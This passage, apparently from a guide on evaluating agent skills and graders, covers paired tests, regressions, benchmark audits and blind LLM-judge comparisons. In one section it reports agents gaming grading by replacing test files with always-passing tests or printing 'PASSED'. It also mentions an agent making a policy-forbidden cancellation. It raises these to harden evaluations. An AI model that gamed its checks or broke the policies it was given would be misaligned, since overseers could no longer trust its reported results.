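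The two methods often disagreed. On one set of mathematics problems, Llama-3.3-70B scored 14.2 points higher on problems where it had retrieved a skill than on the rest. But on the problems where it had retrieved a skill, it scored 39.4 points lower than it had without the search tool. In the programming results, the two figures had opposite signs in 17 of the 52 combinations of model and problem sample. In ten of the 17, the simple comparison made the skills look helpful and the paired one did not, which is the kind of case Cho and Park emphasize. In the other seven, the simple comparison made helpful skills look harmful.

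Pairing removes the difference in difficulty between tasks, but Zhang shows that another bias can remain. Whether an agent opens a tool may depend on how that particular run is going. Suppose a tool is useless, and every run passes with probability 0.5 whether or not the tool is available. Suppose also that the agent opens the tool in exactly the runs that pass, perhaps because it consults a final checklist only when it has a working solution. An evaluator who keeps only those runs, and pairs each with an independent run without the tool, will find:

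- Pass rate with the tool, in runs where the agent opened it: 1
- Pass rate without the tool, on the same tasks: 0.5
- Trigger-conditioned lift: 1 − 0.5 = 0.5

The useless tool seems to add 50 points. In the remaining runs, the lift is 0 − 0.5 = −0.5. Each group contains half the runs, so the total effect is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = 0, as it should be for this tool. If the agent instead opened the tool only in runs that were going to fail, the trigger-conditioned lift would be −0.5, and the tool would look harmful.

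The size of the bias also depends on how the two runs are linked. If a single coin toss decided both, they would always pass or fail together, and the trigger-conditioned lift would be 1 − 1 = 0. Cho and Park gave both runs the same random seed, the number that starts a model's sequence of random choices. But only one of the two prompts describes the search tool, so sharing a seed may not make the runs similar, and the remaining bias is unknown.

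A further experiment makes it doubtful that bad advice caused the losses. Cho and Park replaced the skills with other text for two models that had done badly with them. DeepSeek-V3.2 had a trigger-conditioned lift of −15.9 points with the real skills, −15.1 with irrelevant skills, −10.2 with uninformative filler and −9.1 with deliberately misleading text. If the model had been following the text, the misleading version should have caused the largest loss, but it caused the smallest. Any added text may have disrupted the model's answers, or the model may have searched more often in runs that would have failed anyway. Cho and Park caution that their measure is not an unbiased causal effect. Their problems were also much shorter than typical agent tasks, and several of the models, such as GPT-4o-mini, were old by the time the paper appeared.

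The trigger-conditioned lift is still useful for diagnosis if the evaluator reports it alongside the other figures. Suppose the finance team's agent opened the skill on 12 of the 20 tasks and passed four more of those than the baseline, for a lift of 33.3 points. On the other eight tasks it passed one more, for a lift of 12.5 points. The overall lift is (12/20) × 33.3 + (8/20) × 12.5 = 25 points, as before. The extra pass among the eight tasks where the agent didn't open the skill could be luck, or the skill's description alone may have helped.

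To measure the effect of opening the skill, the evaluator has to control whether the agent opens it. Zhang proposes stopping a run when the agent is about to open the skill and continuing it in two copies, one that loads the skill and one that does not. Both copies have the same remaining budget and keep the skill's description in view, since the description may help on its own. If descriptions improved every task and the full instructions were useless, the total effect would be positive even among runs that opened a skill, although opening it made no difference.

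### What gains and regressions mean

The finance team's net improvement of five tasks could come, for example, from five gains (tasks that failed without the skill and passed with it) and no regressions (tasks that passed without it and failed with it), or from ten gains and five regressions. The lift is the same in both cases, but in the second the team would probably want to look into the five regressions before installing the skill.

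Tank and Nama (2026) counted both in *The Regression Tax*, using 94 questions about US Treasury documents and 392 spreadsheet edits, for a total of 486 office tasks. Three pairings of model and harness attempted each task once without skills and once with each of three skill libraries. Across all comparisons, they found 553 gains and 324 regressions, so regressions canceled 59% of the gains. Every library had at least two regressions on each set of tasks.

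A task can pass without the skills and fail with them by chance, so the 324 regressions don't show that the skills harmed 324 tasks. In Zhang's example, a tool has no effect on tasks that pass half the time in both conditions. If the runs are independent, the chance that a task passes without the tool and fails with it is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. With 100 such tasks, an evaluator should expect about 25 regressions and 25 gains. More generally, the expected share of regressions is the average of μ₀(x) × (1 − μ₁(x)). For a tool with no effect on tasks that pass 90% of the time, this is 0.9 × 0.1 = 9%.

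Tank and Nama did not repeat their baseline, so they can't say how many results would have changed without any skills, but part of their data suggests that many would have. GPT-5.4-mini, running in Codex, opened a skill on at most 1% of the spreadsheet tasks. Even so, its results with the three libraries differed from the baseline in 13.7% of 1,176 comparisons, with 88 gains and 73 regressions. Liu and Han found that 13% of results changed when they reran an unchanged configuration on hard programming tasks. The tasks were different, so this is only a rough check, but chance could plausibly account for most of the changes.

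Tank and Nama offer another explanation, which they call osmosis: the skills' descriptions stay in the prompt and can influence an agent that never opens the files. In their main example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to calculate an average customs-duty rate. Without skills, it correctly answered about 37.7%. With each of the three libraries, it gave the same wrong answer, 38.757%, without opening a skill. Tank and Nama link the error to the words "revised" and "customs" in two descriptions. That is possible, but the correct answer came from a single run. If the agent usually answers 38.757% even without skills and was right once by chance, the results would look the same. More runs without skills would help to distinguish the two explanations, as would a condition that Tank and Nama recommend, in which the agent sees the descriptions but cannot open the skills.

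Using one baseline run for three comparisons also inflates the counts of gains and regressions, because one lucky baseline pass can produce three regressions and one unlucky failure can produce three gains. The skills came from an analysis of failures on the same benchmark, so they may help less on new tasks. Of the 663 failed runs with formulas in the graded cells, 226 had correct formulas that the spreadsheet grader could not evaluate. Tank and Nama give corrected scores only for runs with skills, and these can't be compared with the uncorrected baseline.

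Some of the results are too one-sided to be due to chance. On the spreadsheet tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code had 59 to 66 gains and 16 to 20 regressions, depending on the library, and its pass rate rose from 70.2% to between 81.1% and 82.1%.

Three runs per condition are still too few for a simple count of harmed tasks. Take Zhang's useless tool again, with a pass probability of 0.5 in both conditions. The chances of 0, 1, 2 and 3 passes in three runs are 1/8, 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8. The two conditions therefore tie with probability

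(1/8)² + (3/8)² + (3/8)² + (1/8)² = 20/64

The remaining 44/64 splits equally between tasks that look better with the tool and tasks that look worse. An evaluator who counts every task with a lower average as harmed will report 22/64, or about 34%, when the true figure is zero. Adding more tasks makes this figure more stable but doesn't correct it. Zhang suggests calculating a confidence interval for the difference on each task, widened to allow for the number of tasks. The evaluator can then report the share of tasks that are clearly worse and the share that might be. None of the studies in the review did this.

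Regressions can also look rare simply because the baseline seldom passes. *Beyond Gain* (2026) describes a test on 83 SkillsBench tasks, with skills that a program retrieved from a public collection:

| | Passes with skills | Fails with skills |
|---|---|---|
| Passes without skills | 6% | 4% |
| Fails without skills | 13% | 77% |

The lift is 13 − 4 = 9 points. Only 10% of the pairs passed without skills, so a regression rate of 4% means that four in ten of those pairs failed with skills. Some of these regressions may again be due to chance. In the 77% of pairs that failed with and without skills, the skills did not change the result, and the agent still needed help.

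### Comparisons with an equal budget

Skills and memory systems use tokens that the agent could have used to work longer. An ordinary comparison is still valid, because the extra token use comes with the tool the team is deciding whether to install. But a claim that the tool uses tokens efficiently requires a baseline with a similar token budget.

Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues made this comparison for agents that use websites in *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026). They tested three systems that learn from earlier tasks as the agent works. Agent Workflow Memory stores written workflows, Agent Skill Induction writes small reusable programs, and ReasoningBank records lessons from successes and failures. Agents with these systems could take 10 steps per task. They were compared with a plain agent that had no memory but could take 15 steps, and a simple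 program removed duplicated text from the web pages the plain agent read.

The main test used 655 tasks from WebArena, a set of simulated websites, with three models and three runs for each configuration. The plain 15-step agent had the highest average success rate with every model. The table shows the results for Gemini 3 Flash, including two versions of the plain agent from a separate part of the study, averaged here over all the tasks.

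| Agent | Maximum steps | Success (%) | Tokens per task (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 10 | 41.4 | 72.7 |
| Plain | 15 | 45.4 | 82.7 |
| Plain, duplicated text removed | 15 | 44.8 | 73.6 |
| With Agent Workflow Memory | 10 | 39.3 | 99.3 |
| With Agent Skill Induction | 10 | 41.0 | 107.3 |
| With ReasoningBank | 10 | 39.3 | 82.6 |

Hajimiri and colleagues conclude that the gains from such systems often disappear when the plain agent has a similar budget. In this table, however, none of the three systems showed an overall gain, even over the plain 10-step agent. The conclusion fits some individual websites better. On the administration pages of an online shop, Agent Skill Induction succeeded on 52.8% of tasks, 4.0 points more than the plain 10-step agent. The 15-step agent with duplicated text removed reached 55.7% with fewer tokens, about 99,000 per task instead of 139,000.

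The budgets were only roughly equal because the researchers limited steps, not tokens. With GPT-5.4-mini, the plain agent used about 90,000 tokens per task, compared with 81,000 for ReasoningBank. The tasks were mostly self-contained, so memory had little chance to help. All three systems also used part of their budgets to learn during the test, whereas a team writes a skill once and can use it many times. The study is therefore weak evidence about skills written in advance.

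*Learning by Doing* (November 2026) has more relevant evidence on prepared skills. It compares agents with skills at the lowest reasoning effort to agents without skills at the highest. Across three models and three benchmarks, the agents with skills did better in six of nine comparisons. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 56.8% on EnterpriseOps-Gym with skills and 49.9% without, but GPT-6 Luna scored 21.6% on τ³-bench with skills and 38.9% without. The agents without skills probably had the larger budget, so the six wins are good evidence that skills can replace extra reasoning, while the three losses don't show that skills are inefficient. Teams can also combine skills with extra reasoning, since skills raised the pass rate on τ³-bench at every effort level tested.

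### The effect of a larger library

Kevin and colleagues found a lower pass rate when the agent could see 50 skills than when it could see only one. Song and Wei (*More Skills, Worse Agents?*, 2026) tested libraries of up to 202 skills on SkillsBench tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They started with libraries of only skills known to help with the task and then expanded them. The pass rate was 8 points lower with 52 skills, 14 points lower with 102 and 21 points lower with 202. These figures compare libraries with one another, so an agent with 202 skills could still do better than one with none.

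Song and Wei divided the loss into two parts. One part arises because the agent more often opens the wrong skills or none. In a task about counting coins in a Mario video, for example, the agent opened an unhelpful skill for extracting video frames in all 26 runs, apparently because its description seemed to fit the request. The other part is any loss that remains when the agent chooses the same skills, which could come from the longer prompt. With 202 skills, the estimates were 14 points for choosing badly (95% confidence interval 6 to 26) and 7 points for the longer prompt (−13 to 25). Song and Wei conclude that the choice of skills is the main problem and that the longer prompt has little effect. The data support the first conclusion better than the second, because the interval for the longer prompt reaches 25 points and so doesn't rule out a large effect.

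The study covers only 38 combinations of task and model, all chosen because the skills had raised the pass rate by at least 4 points. Zhang notes that the paper does not state whether separate runs were used to choose the combinations and to measure the loss. If the same runs were used, some combinations qualified through lucky runs with the small library, and the measured losses are too large. This error would be the same for all three library sizes, so it would not affect the differences between them. The 13-point fall between 52 and 202 skills is therefore more reliable than the full 21-point fall.

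Later studies also found that agents use relevant skills less as libraries grow, but attribute the decline mainly to agents opening no skill at all. In *Skill-Use* (2026), most of the decline came when the library grew from one skill to ten, and growing it further to 30 made little difference. *Lost in Implicit Routing* (2026) reports that hiding the descriptions of irrelevant skills largely restored the use of relevant ones. A team with a large library might therefore recover some of the lost lift by showing the agent a shorter list of skills.

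### What a report must state

Zhang borrows from a guideline for clinical trials, which requires researchers to define the population, the treatment, the outcome, the summary figure and the handling of events that disrupt the treatment. For an agent, such events include never opening the skill, running out of tokens and losing the connection to a server. The table adapts these requirements to a paired evaluation, with entries that the finance team might write.

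| Item | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Which tasks the evaluator used, how they were chosen and what work they represent | 20 spreadsheet requests from the team's past work |
| Contrast | What differs between the conditions, what stays the same, and how often the agent opened the tool | Skill folder present or absent; same model, harness, prompts and other skills; agent opened the skill on 12 of 20 tasks |
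| Outcome | What counts as success and what grades it | A program checks the workbook; every assertion must hold |
| Budget | Limits on steps, time and tokens, and average use in each condition | Same limits in both conditions; actual token use reported, but no equal-budget comparison |
| Runs per task | Number of runs in each condition, any shared seeds, and the counts of gains and regressions | One run per task in each condition, with no shared seed; gains and regressions listed by task |
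| Handling of failures | How timeouts, crashes and missing runs affect the score, and how many occurred in each condition | Timeouts count as failures; runs that a server fault interrupted are repeated; counts given for both conditions |

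## Objectively checkable assertions

The finance team counts a task as passed when a program confirms every assertion about the finished workbook. Its 25-point lift is therefore only as trustworthy as those assertions. Audits of well-known benchmarks have found grading programs that reject correct work and accept faulty work.

### From a request to a list of checks

Assertions check different things depending on the task. For a document, an assertion may check the contents of a file. For software, it is usually a unit test, a short program that runs part of the agent's code and compares the result with the expected one. When an agent changes records, an assertion can check the final state of the database. Assertions can also require or forbid particular actions. Anthropic combines several of these checks in an example about a customer who wants a refund. The database must show a resolved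 ticket and a processed refund, the transcript must include an identity check, and the conversation must not exceed 10 turns.

Suppose one of the finance team's requests is "Put the total of the July expenses in cell B12, make sure it updates if the figures change, and save the workbook as july.xlsx." The ten expenses in cells B2 to B11 add up to 4,310. The team's first list of assertions might look like this:

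| Assertion | What a pass shows |
|---|---|
| The output folder contains a file named july.xlsx | Very little, since an empty workbook would pass |
| After recalculation, B12 is 4,310 to the nearest cent | The total is right, although the agent may have typed it in |
| Raising B5 by 100 and recalculating changes B12 to 4,410 | The total responds to a change in the figures |
| B12 contains exactly the formula =SUM(B2:B11) | The agent chose the same formula as the team |
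| Cells A1 to B11 match the original workbook | The agent did not alter the data |
| The transcript contains no call to the email tool | The agent did not email the figures to anyone |

The exact-formula assertion wrongly rejects =SUM($B$2:$B$11), which gives the same total and updates the same way. The team should delete this assertion because two others already test the requested behavior. The file-exists assertion is weak but harmless, and it makes it easy to see when an agent saved nothing.

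Anthropic's rule is that everything the grader checks should be clear from the task description. An audit of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, found tasks that broke this rule. A task might ask for a script without saying where to save it, while the tests checked only one location.

### Assertions that need a model

A program can check all six assertions in the table. "The note gives the main reason why travel costs rose" is also true or false, but someone has to read the note to check it. Evaluators often give such plain-language assertions to a model, and the model's errors then affect the results, so phrasing a criterion as a true-or-false statement does not make the verdict objective.

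Some vague criteria can be made precise enough for a program to check. "The workbook is well organized" might become "each month has its own sheet", if the request asks for monthly sheets. But the skill-creator instructions on Public Agent Wiki warn against forcing assertions onto qualities such as writing style. A team that uses both programs and LLM judges should report their results separately, so readers can see how much of the lift depends on a model's judgment.

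### Outcome checks and transcript checks

Five of the six spreadsheet assertions check the outcome, and the one about email checks the transcript. Outcome checks let the agent work in its own way, so a transcript check is justified only when the action itself matters. For example, the database may look the same after a refund whether or not the agent verified the customer's identity.

A transcript check should look for the tool call and its result rather than the agent's statement that it did something. In a paired comparison, it should not test for actions that only one condition allows, such as opening the skill.

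### Combining several verdicts into one score

A task can be scored all-or-nothing, so that it passes only if every assertion holds, or fractionally, so that its score is the share of assertions that hold. Anthropic recommends partial credit for tasks with several components, because a support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to issue the refund is better than one that fails immediately.

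The choice between fractional and all-or-nothing scoring can reverse a comparison between two skills. Suppose each task has five assertions. Skill A raises the number that hold from four to five on every task, and skill B raises it from two to four. Fractional scoring gives skill A a lift of 20 points and skill B a lift of 40, while all-or-nothing scoring gives them 100 and 0. If a workbook with one error is useless to the finance team, all-or-nothing scoring fits the team's needs better.

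All-or-nothing scoring also accumulates grading errors. If each of five assertions wrongly rejects 2% of correct workbooks, and these errors are independent, the full list rejects 1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 9.6% of correct workbooks.

An assertion that always passes in both conditions, or always fails in both, adds nothing to the lift. With fractional scoring and m assertions,

lift = (1/m) Σ (pass rate of assertion j with the tool − its pass rate without the tool)

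An assertion that gives the same result in every run adds zero to the sum but still counts in m. If three of five assertions always pass and the pass rates of the other two rise from 50% to 100%, the lift is (0.5 + 0.5)/5 = 20 percentage points. Without the three constant assertions, it would be 50 points.

With all-or-nothing scoring, an assertion that always passes has no effect, but one that always fails sets every score to zero and hides any benefit from the tool. The exact-formula assertion would always fail if the agent always wrote its formulas with dollar signs.

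If an assertion never passes, the team should check it for bugs. An assertion that always passes, such as one that the original data are unchanged, may still be worth keeping as a safeguard, but the team can report it separately. The team should make these decisions using trial runs, because removing assertions that always or never pass after seeing the final results makes a fractional lift look larger.

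### How grading errors affect the lift

A grader makes a false pass when it accepts incorrect work and a false failure when it rejects correct work. Let p be the true pass rate, f the share of correct runs that the grader rejects, and g the share of incorrect runs that it accepts. Then

measured pass rate = p × (1 − f) + (1 − p) × g

Suppose an assertion wrongly fails a fraction f of correct results and wrongly passes a fraction g of incorrect ones. If both rates are the same with and without the tool, the measured lift shrinks to (1 − f − g) times the true lift. With f = 20% and g = 5%, a true lift of 25 percentage points is measured as 18.75.

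Errors that differ between conditions are more dangerous. Suppose a skill does not improve the work, and half the runs are correct with or without it. But the skill happens to specify the exact format that the grader requires, so f falls from 20% to zero. The measured pass rate then rises from 42.5% to 52.5%, and the skill appears to add 10 percentage points.

Error rates do vary this much between agents. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,302 transcripts of agents using websites, from five benchmarks and four models. Six experts used the screenshots, actions and stated reasoning to judge whether each run had succeeded. The benchmarks' own rules accepted only 55.9% of the runs the experts considered successful. The experts agreed with 83.8% of the rules' acceptances. One rule rejected a correct answer because the agent named Acadia National Park in a full sentence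 instead of giving the name by itself.

On WebArena, the set of simulated websites, the rules lowered the success rates of some models far more than others:

| Model | Success according to experts (%) | Success according to rules (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1 | 30.8 | −24.3 |
| GPT-4o | 42.3 | 25.6 | −16.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3 | 29.5 | −3.8 |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4 | 18.4 | −4.0 |

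The experts scored GPT-4o 9 points higher than Qwen2.5-VL, but its score was almost 4 points lower under the rules. When a second expert labeled GPT-4o's WebArena runs, the two experts agreed on 89.3% of them, so the expert labels also contain some errors. The models are old, and the comparison is between models, not runs with and without a tool. But a skill that led an agent to answer in full sentences could lower its score under the rules in the same way.

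*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite error in WebArena. Some of the benchmark's rules check only that the response contains the right answer, so an agent can pass even if it adds irrelevant or wrong material. These rules and a lenient LLM judge together raised scores by 1.4 to 5.2 percentage points. The two findings are compatible, because a benchmark can be too strict on some tasks and too lenient on others.

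### Audits of software tests

Researchers have examined the tests of SWE-bench Verified more closely than those of almost any other agent benchmark. The benchmark contains 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. The agent receives the code and a description of the issue, then writes a code change, called a patch. Hidden tests then check the patch. Most of these tests come from the original developer's fix and were written to confirm that fix, not to accept every possible one.

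OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests enforced details of one particular solution, and in 18.8% they checked for functions that the description did not mention. For example, one test imports a function called get_annotation, a name the issue never mentions, so a working patch that names the function something else will fail. The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 had trouble with. The flawed tasks number about 82, or 16% of the full benchmark, and the 362 tasks outside the sample were not audited.

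In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) examined all 500 tasks. They used two LLM judges to compare each task's description with its tests, and flagged the task if both judges found that a reasonable fix could fail the tests. This flagged 117 tasks, or 23%. On a separate set of clear-cut cases, the judges had flagged 89% of the tasks with overly strict tests and 4% of the sound ones. One flagged task asks for a date form that does not crash when given an enormous year. Its test requires the form to return the text "0-0-0", which is not in the description.

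To check the flags, Aggarwal and Hu had a model loosen the strict tests, then regraded 2,186 patches that had failed them, and 61% passed. That figure is an upper limit on the share of these patches that the original tests had wrongly rejected, because looser tests also accept more faulty patches. When the model had to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed. One loosened test would accept any absolute file path that contained the name "pylint", including wrong ones.

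The benchmark also has false passes. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used a model to write additional tests, some designed to catch patches that look right but are wrong. Of 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, 2,184 (19.8%) failed the additional ones, and the leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. In one task, the original test used only text passwords, so 25 patches passed even though they did not convert other kinds of password, such as numbers, into the text the program needs.

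Yu and colleagues found that the added tests for 53 of the 500 tasks wrongly required details of the original fix, and they corrected those tests before reporting the main results. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) notes that this is the share of tasks with faulty added tests, not the share of good patches that the tests rejected. Even with those tasks excluded, the stronger tests rejected 1,683 patches. An earlier study of three systems, cited in *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026), found that an average of 7.8% of passing patches were wrong. The researchers studied different agents and differed in how hard they looked for errors, so neither estimate is a fixed error rate for the benchmark.

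A newer benchmark had similar problems. OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* it estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) then repaired or removed 480 of those tasks in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*. Their count is higher partly because it includes every repair to a task's grading files. In 141 cases, the main problem was a requirement missing from the instructions. For example, one test required the name "Sample", but agents that followed the instructions reported "Sample.app".

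A team that writes its assertions while looking at one finished workbook runs the same risk, because it can easily mistake a detail of that workbook for a requirement.

### Four graders on the same runs

Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, compared program checks with LLM judges on τ²-bench, where an agent serves simulated customers of an airline or a shop and has to follow a written policy. Two models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, attempted 90 tasks three times under each of four arrangements of safety checks, for a total of 2,160 runs. Four graders scored every run:

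- Native scoring, the benchmark's own program, compares the final database and the required actions with a reference answer.
- An LLM judge, GPT-4.1 mini, reads the transcript, including the tool calls.
- A second version of this judge also reads the policy.
- A commit-boundary check compares two facts: whether the task called for a change to the database, and whether the agent made one.

Two people independently labeled 120 of the runs without seeing the graders' verdicts or the reference answers, and settled their disagreements afterward. Im weighted this sample to represent all 2,160 runs. The table shows how well each grader matched the people on whether the agent had handled the request correctly.

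| Grader | Agreement with people (%) | False passes (% of all runs) | False failures (% of all runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native scoring | 81.8 | 7.0 | 11.2 |
| Commit-boundary check | 76.6 | 21.6 | 1.9 |
| LLM judge with the policy | 62.2 | 37.8 | 0.0 |
| LLM judge | 58.4 | 39.9 | 1.8 |

The ordinary judge agreed with the people barely more often than a grader that passed every run, which would have agreed with them 56.8% of the time. The judge was consistent, however, and gave the same verdict twice on 98.2% of the runs.

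In one run, a customer asked the agent to cancel a reservation, and the agent did so even though the policy forbade it. The conversation ended politely, and the judge passed the run. The labeled sample contained 11 forbidden changes of this kind. The judge passed all of them, whether or not it was given the policy, while native scoring and the commit-boundary check marked all 11 as failures.

The commit-boundary check's perfect result is unsurprising, because Im counted a run among the 11 only if the agent made a change that the reference answer did not call for, which is exactly what the check detects. The check does not test whether an expected change had the right content, and it passed 25 labeled runs in which the agent made an expected change with the wrong content or at the wrong time.

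A stronger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, narrowed the gap. Without the policy, it agreed with the people on 73.7% of the runs and passed six of the 11 forbidden changes. With the policy, it caught all 11 but also failed 40 of the 55 runs that the people considered fully correct. The study covers only one benchmark, and Im and a colleague from the same organization labeled the runs. Even so, a program can check a database for forbidden changes, so there is little reason to have a model infer them from a conversation.

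### Testing the checks

These failures suggest several tests that a team can carry out before it relies on its assertions.

1. **Submit a reference solution.** It must pass. If it fails, either the solution or an assertion is wrong.
2. **Submit nothing.** An empty answer, or the original file without changes, must fail the task as a whole, although individual safeguards may pass. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that did nothing succeeded on 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, and outscored an agent based on GPT-4o. Those tasks contained requests that the agent should refuse, and the grader checked only that the database had not changed.
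3. **Submit a correct solution that someone else produced.** For SWE-Bench Pro V2, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference patch worked from each revised instruction. Dan and colleagues accepted the revision only if this engineer's solution passed the hidden tests. The finance team could ask a colleague to complete each request without seeing the assertions.
4. **Submit a plausible wrong answer.** A workbook with 4,310 typed into B12 looks correct, but it must fail because the total will not update.
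5. **Read disputed transcripts.** A person should look at tasks that no run passes, and at runs where two graders disagree. Anthropic notes that when a leading model fails every one of many attempts, the task is usually broken. METR, an organization that tests AI models, found tasks that told agents to reach a certain score while the grader required them to exceed it. Agents that followed the instructions were marked down.

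The transcript reviewer should read runs from both conditions without knowing which condition each run belongs to. A reviewer who corrects only the runs with the skill that were wrongly marked as failures will raise the skill's score and leave grading errors in the baseline runs.

Someone who suspects that an assertion is wrong may be mistaken. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) audited SWE-Gym, a collection of programming tasks for training agents, and accepted a suspected error only when running the code confirmed it. The auditors needed either a specific alternative solution that the tests rejected or an input that exposed a specific faulty patch. The finance team can do the same by saving =SUM($B$2:$B$11) in a workbook and running the grader on it.

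If an assertion requires a detail that the request didn't mention, the team can loosen the assertion and regrade the stored outputs from both conditions. This takes no new runs but may let faulty work pass. The team can instead add the detail to the request, as Dan and colleagues did. This tells agents in both conditions about it, but the team has to run the task again.

### What assertions leave out

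An agent can sometimes satisfy a check without doing the task. Zhu and colleagues showed that an agent could score 100% on the programming benchmark SWE-Lancer by replacing its test files with a test that always passes. Before Dan and colleagues changed the grading of SWE-Bench Pro, an agent could get full marks by replacing the Python program with a script that printed "PASSED". They now copy the agent's patch into a fresh container and grade it there. Teams should also keep expected answers and graders out of the agent's reach.

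A more common objection is that assertions miss quality. A workbook can pass every check in the table and still have confusing labels or a layout that is hard to follow. If a skill mainly makes work clearer, these assertions will show no lift. Adding more assertions helps only up to a point, because a rule such as "each month has its own sheet" would also fail workbooks with other good layouts.

Defenders of assertions reply that they are reproducible and show exactly what went wrong. Reproducibility alone is a weak argument, since Im's judge was highly consistent and still wrong on about four runs in ten. Being able to locate errors is a stronger argument, because when a program rejects a good workbook, someone can find the faulty assertion, correct it and regrade every stored output without running the agent again. It's harder to know why a judge erred or whether a new prompt will introduce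 other errors, as happened when GPT-5.6 Sol received the policy.

Assertions therefore work best for requirements that every acceptable result must meet, such as a correct total and unaltered data. To find out whether the skill also makes workbooks clearer, the finance team needs someone to compare the finished workbooks.

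## Blind comparison of two outputs

In a blind comparison, a judge chooses the better of two outputs for the same task without knowing which condition produced each. The finance team already has the outputs it needs from its 40 runs. If the 15 tasks the agent passed with the skill include all ten it passed without it, then both workbooks for each of those ten tasks are correct, and a blind comparison can show whether the skill also made the workbooks clearer.

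### The procedure

1. For each task, gather the request, the input files and one output from each condition. Leave out the transcripts, which show whether the agent opened the skill.
2. Remove anything that names the condition, such as a folder called "with_skill", an author field inside a file, or a remark like "I followed the spreadsheet skill". Clean both outputs by the same rules.
3. Have a program decide at random, separately for each task, which output becomes A and which becomes B. Keep the key where the judge cannot read it.
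4. Ask the judge to choose A, B or a tie. Use a new session that contains only the request, the inputs, the two outputs and the criteria.
5. Repeat the comparison with the order reversed, in another new session, so that the first verdict cannot influence the second.
6. Store all the verdicts, and only then use the key to convert them into wins, losses and ties for the tool.

Opening the key last prevents the evaluator from rewording the criteria or repeating a few comparisons after seeing which side is ahead.

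The judge sometimes gives different verdicts in the two orders. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), a study of systems that look up documents before answering, records a win only when the judge prefers the same output in both orders. If the judge chooses the output labelled A both times, it has chosen a different output each time, so the pair counts as a tie. The judge may also declare a tie in one order and a winner in the other. Under this rule that is a tie too, but the evaluator should decide in advance how to count such cases.

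Human judges remember a pair they have already seen, so showing the same person both orders is less useful. Instead, two people can each judge a different order.

### Independence of the judge

The judge should not have produced either output or written the tool. A person who wrote a skill, for example, knows what it recommends and will recognize those recommendations in the work. The same is true of an agent that drafted the skill earlier in its session, so an LLM judge needs a new session even if it uses the same model.

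Preferably, the judge also comes from a different model family than the agent, because models tend to favor their own writing. This matters less when the same model produced both outputs. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* compares set-ups that all use GPT-5.1, with GPT-5.1 as the judge, on the argument that self-preference then favors neither side. The argument holds if the tool does not change the style of the output. But if another model wrote the skill, that model's phrasing may show up in only one of the two outputs.

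Using several judges reduces the influence of any one model family. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, uses a panel of Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash to compare agents' reports and presentations, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. One of the three, drawn at random, decides each comparison. This spreads the three families' biases across the results, but no second judge checks each verdict.

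### What blinding cannot hide

Graders may recognize a model by its style even after its name is removed. In *GDPval*, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, experts compared unlabeled documents from several models (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). The researchers removed model names from the file names but did not change the content. They acknowledge that experts may still have recognized some models, because OpenAI's often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

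Skills leave similar traces in the output. If the finance team's skill tells the agent to add a sheet called "Checks", nearly every workbook made with the skill will have one. Deleting the sheet would hide which workbook used the skill, but it would also change the work being judged. Using a new session for each pair at least prevents an LLM judge from learning the pattern across comparisons.

After each verdict, the team could ask the judge to guess which workbook was made with the skill. If the judge guesses correctly on far more than half the pairs, that suggests the blinding failed. But the judge might just be assuming that the skill produced the better workbook, so the team should also ask the reason for each guess.

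Judges can also see how long each output is, and they often favor the longer one. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026), four LLM judges compared summaries. The longer summary won 74% of the decided comparisons, and that share fell to 57% after the researchers equalized the lengths.

### Order effects

An LLM judge may choose differently when the order of the same two outputs is swapped. Zarei and colleagues measured this with summaries of 200 science articles from the *Guardian*. Four models wrote summaries of equal length, which made 1,200 pairs. Each judge compared every pair in both orders and could not declare a tie. The judges contradicted themselves on between 24% and 53% of the pairs, depending on the judge and the prompt layout.

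The preferred position changed with the layout. The table shows how often each judge chose the same position in both orders, as a percentage of all pairs.

| Judge | Article before summaries: first position | Article before summaries: second position | Article after summaries: first position | Article after summaries: second position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 52.3 | 1.0 | 7.2 | 25.5 |
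| GPT-4o-mini | 10.7 | 17.3 | 10.2 | 35.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 15.4 | 11.7 | 8.4 | 40.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 19.3 | 5.9 | 11.3 | 12.3 |

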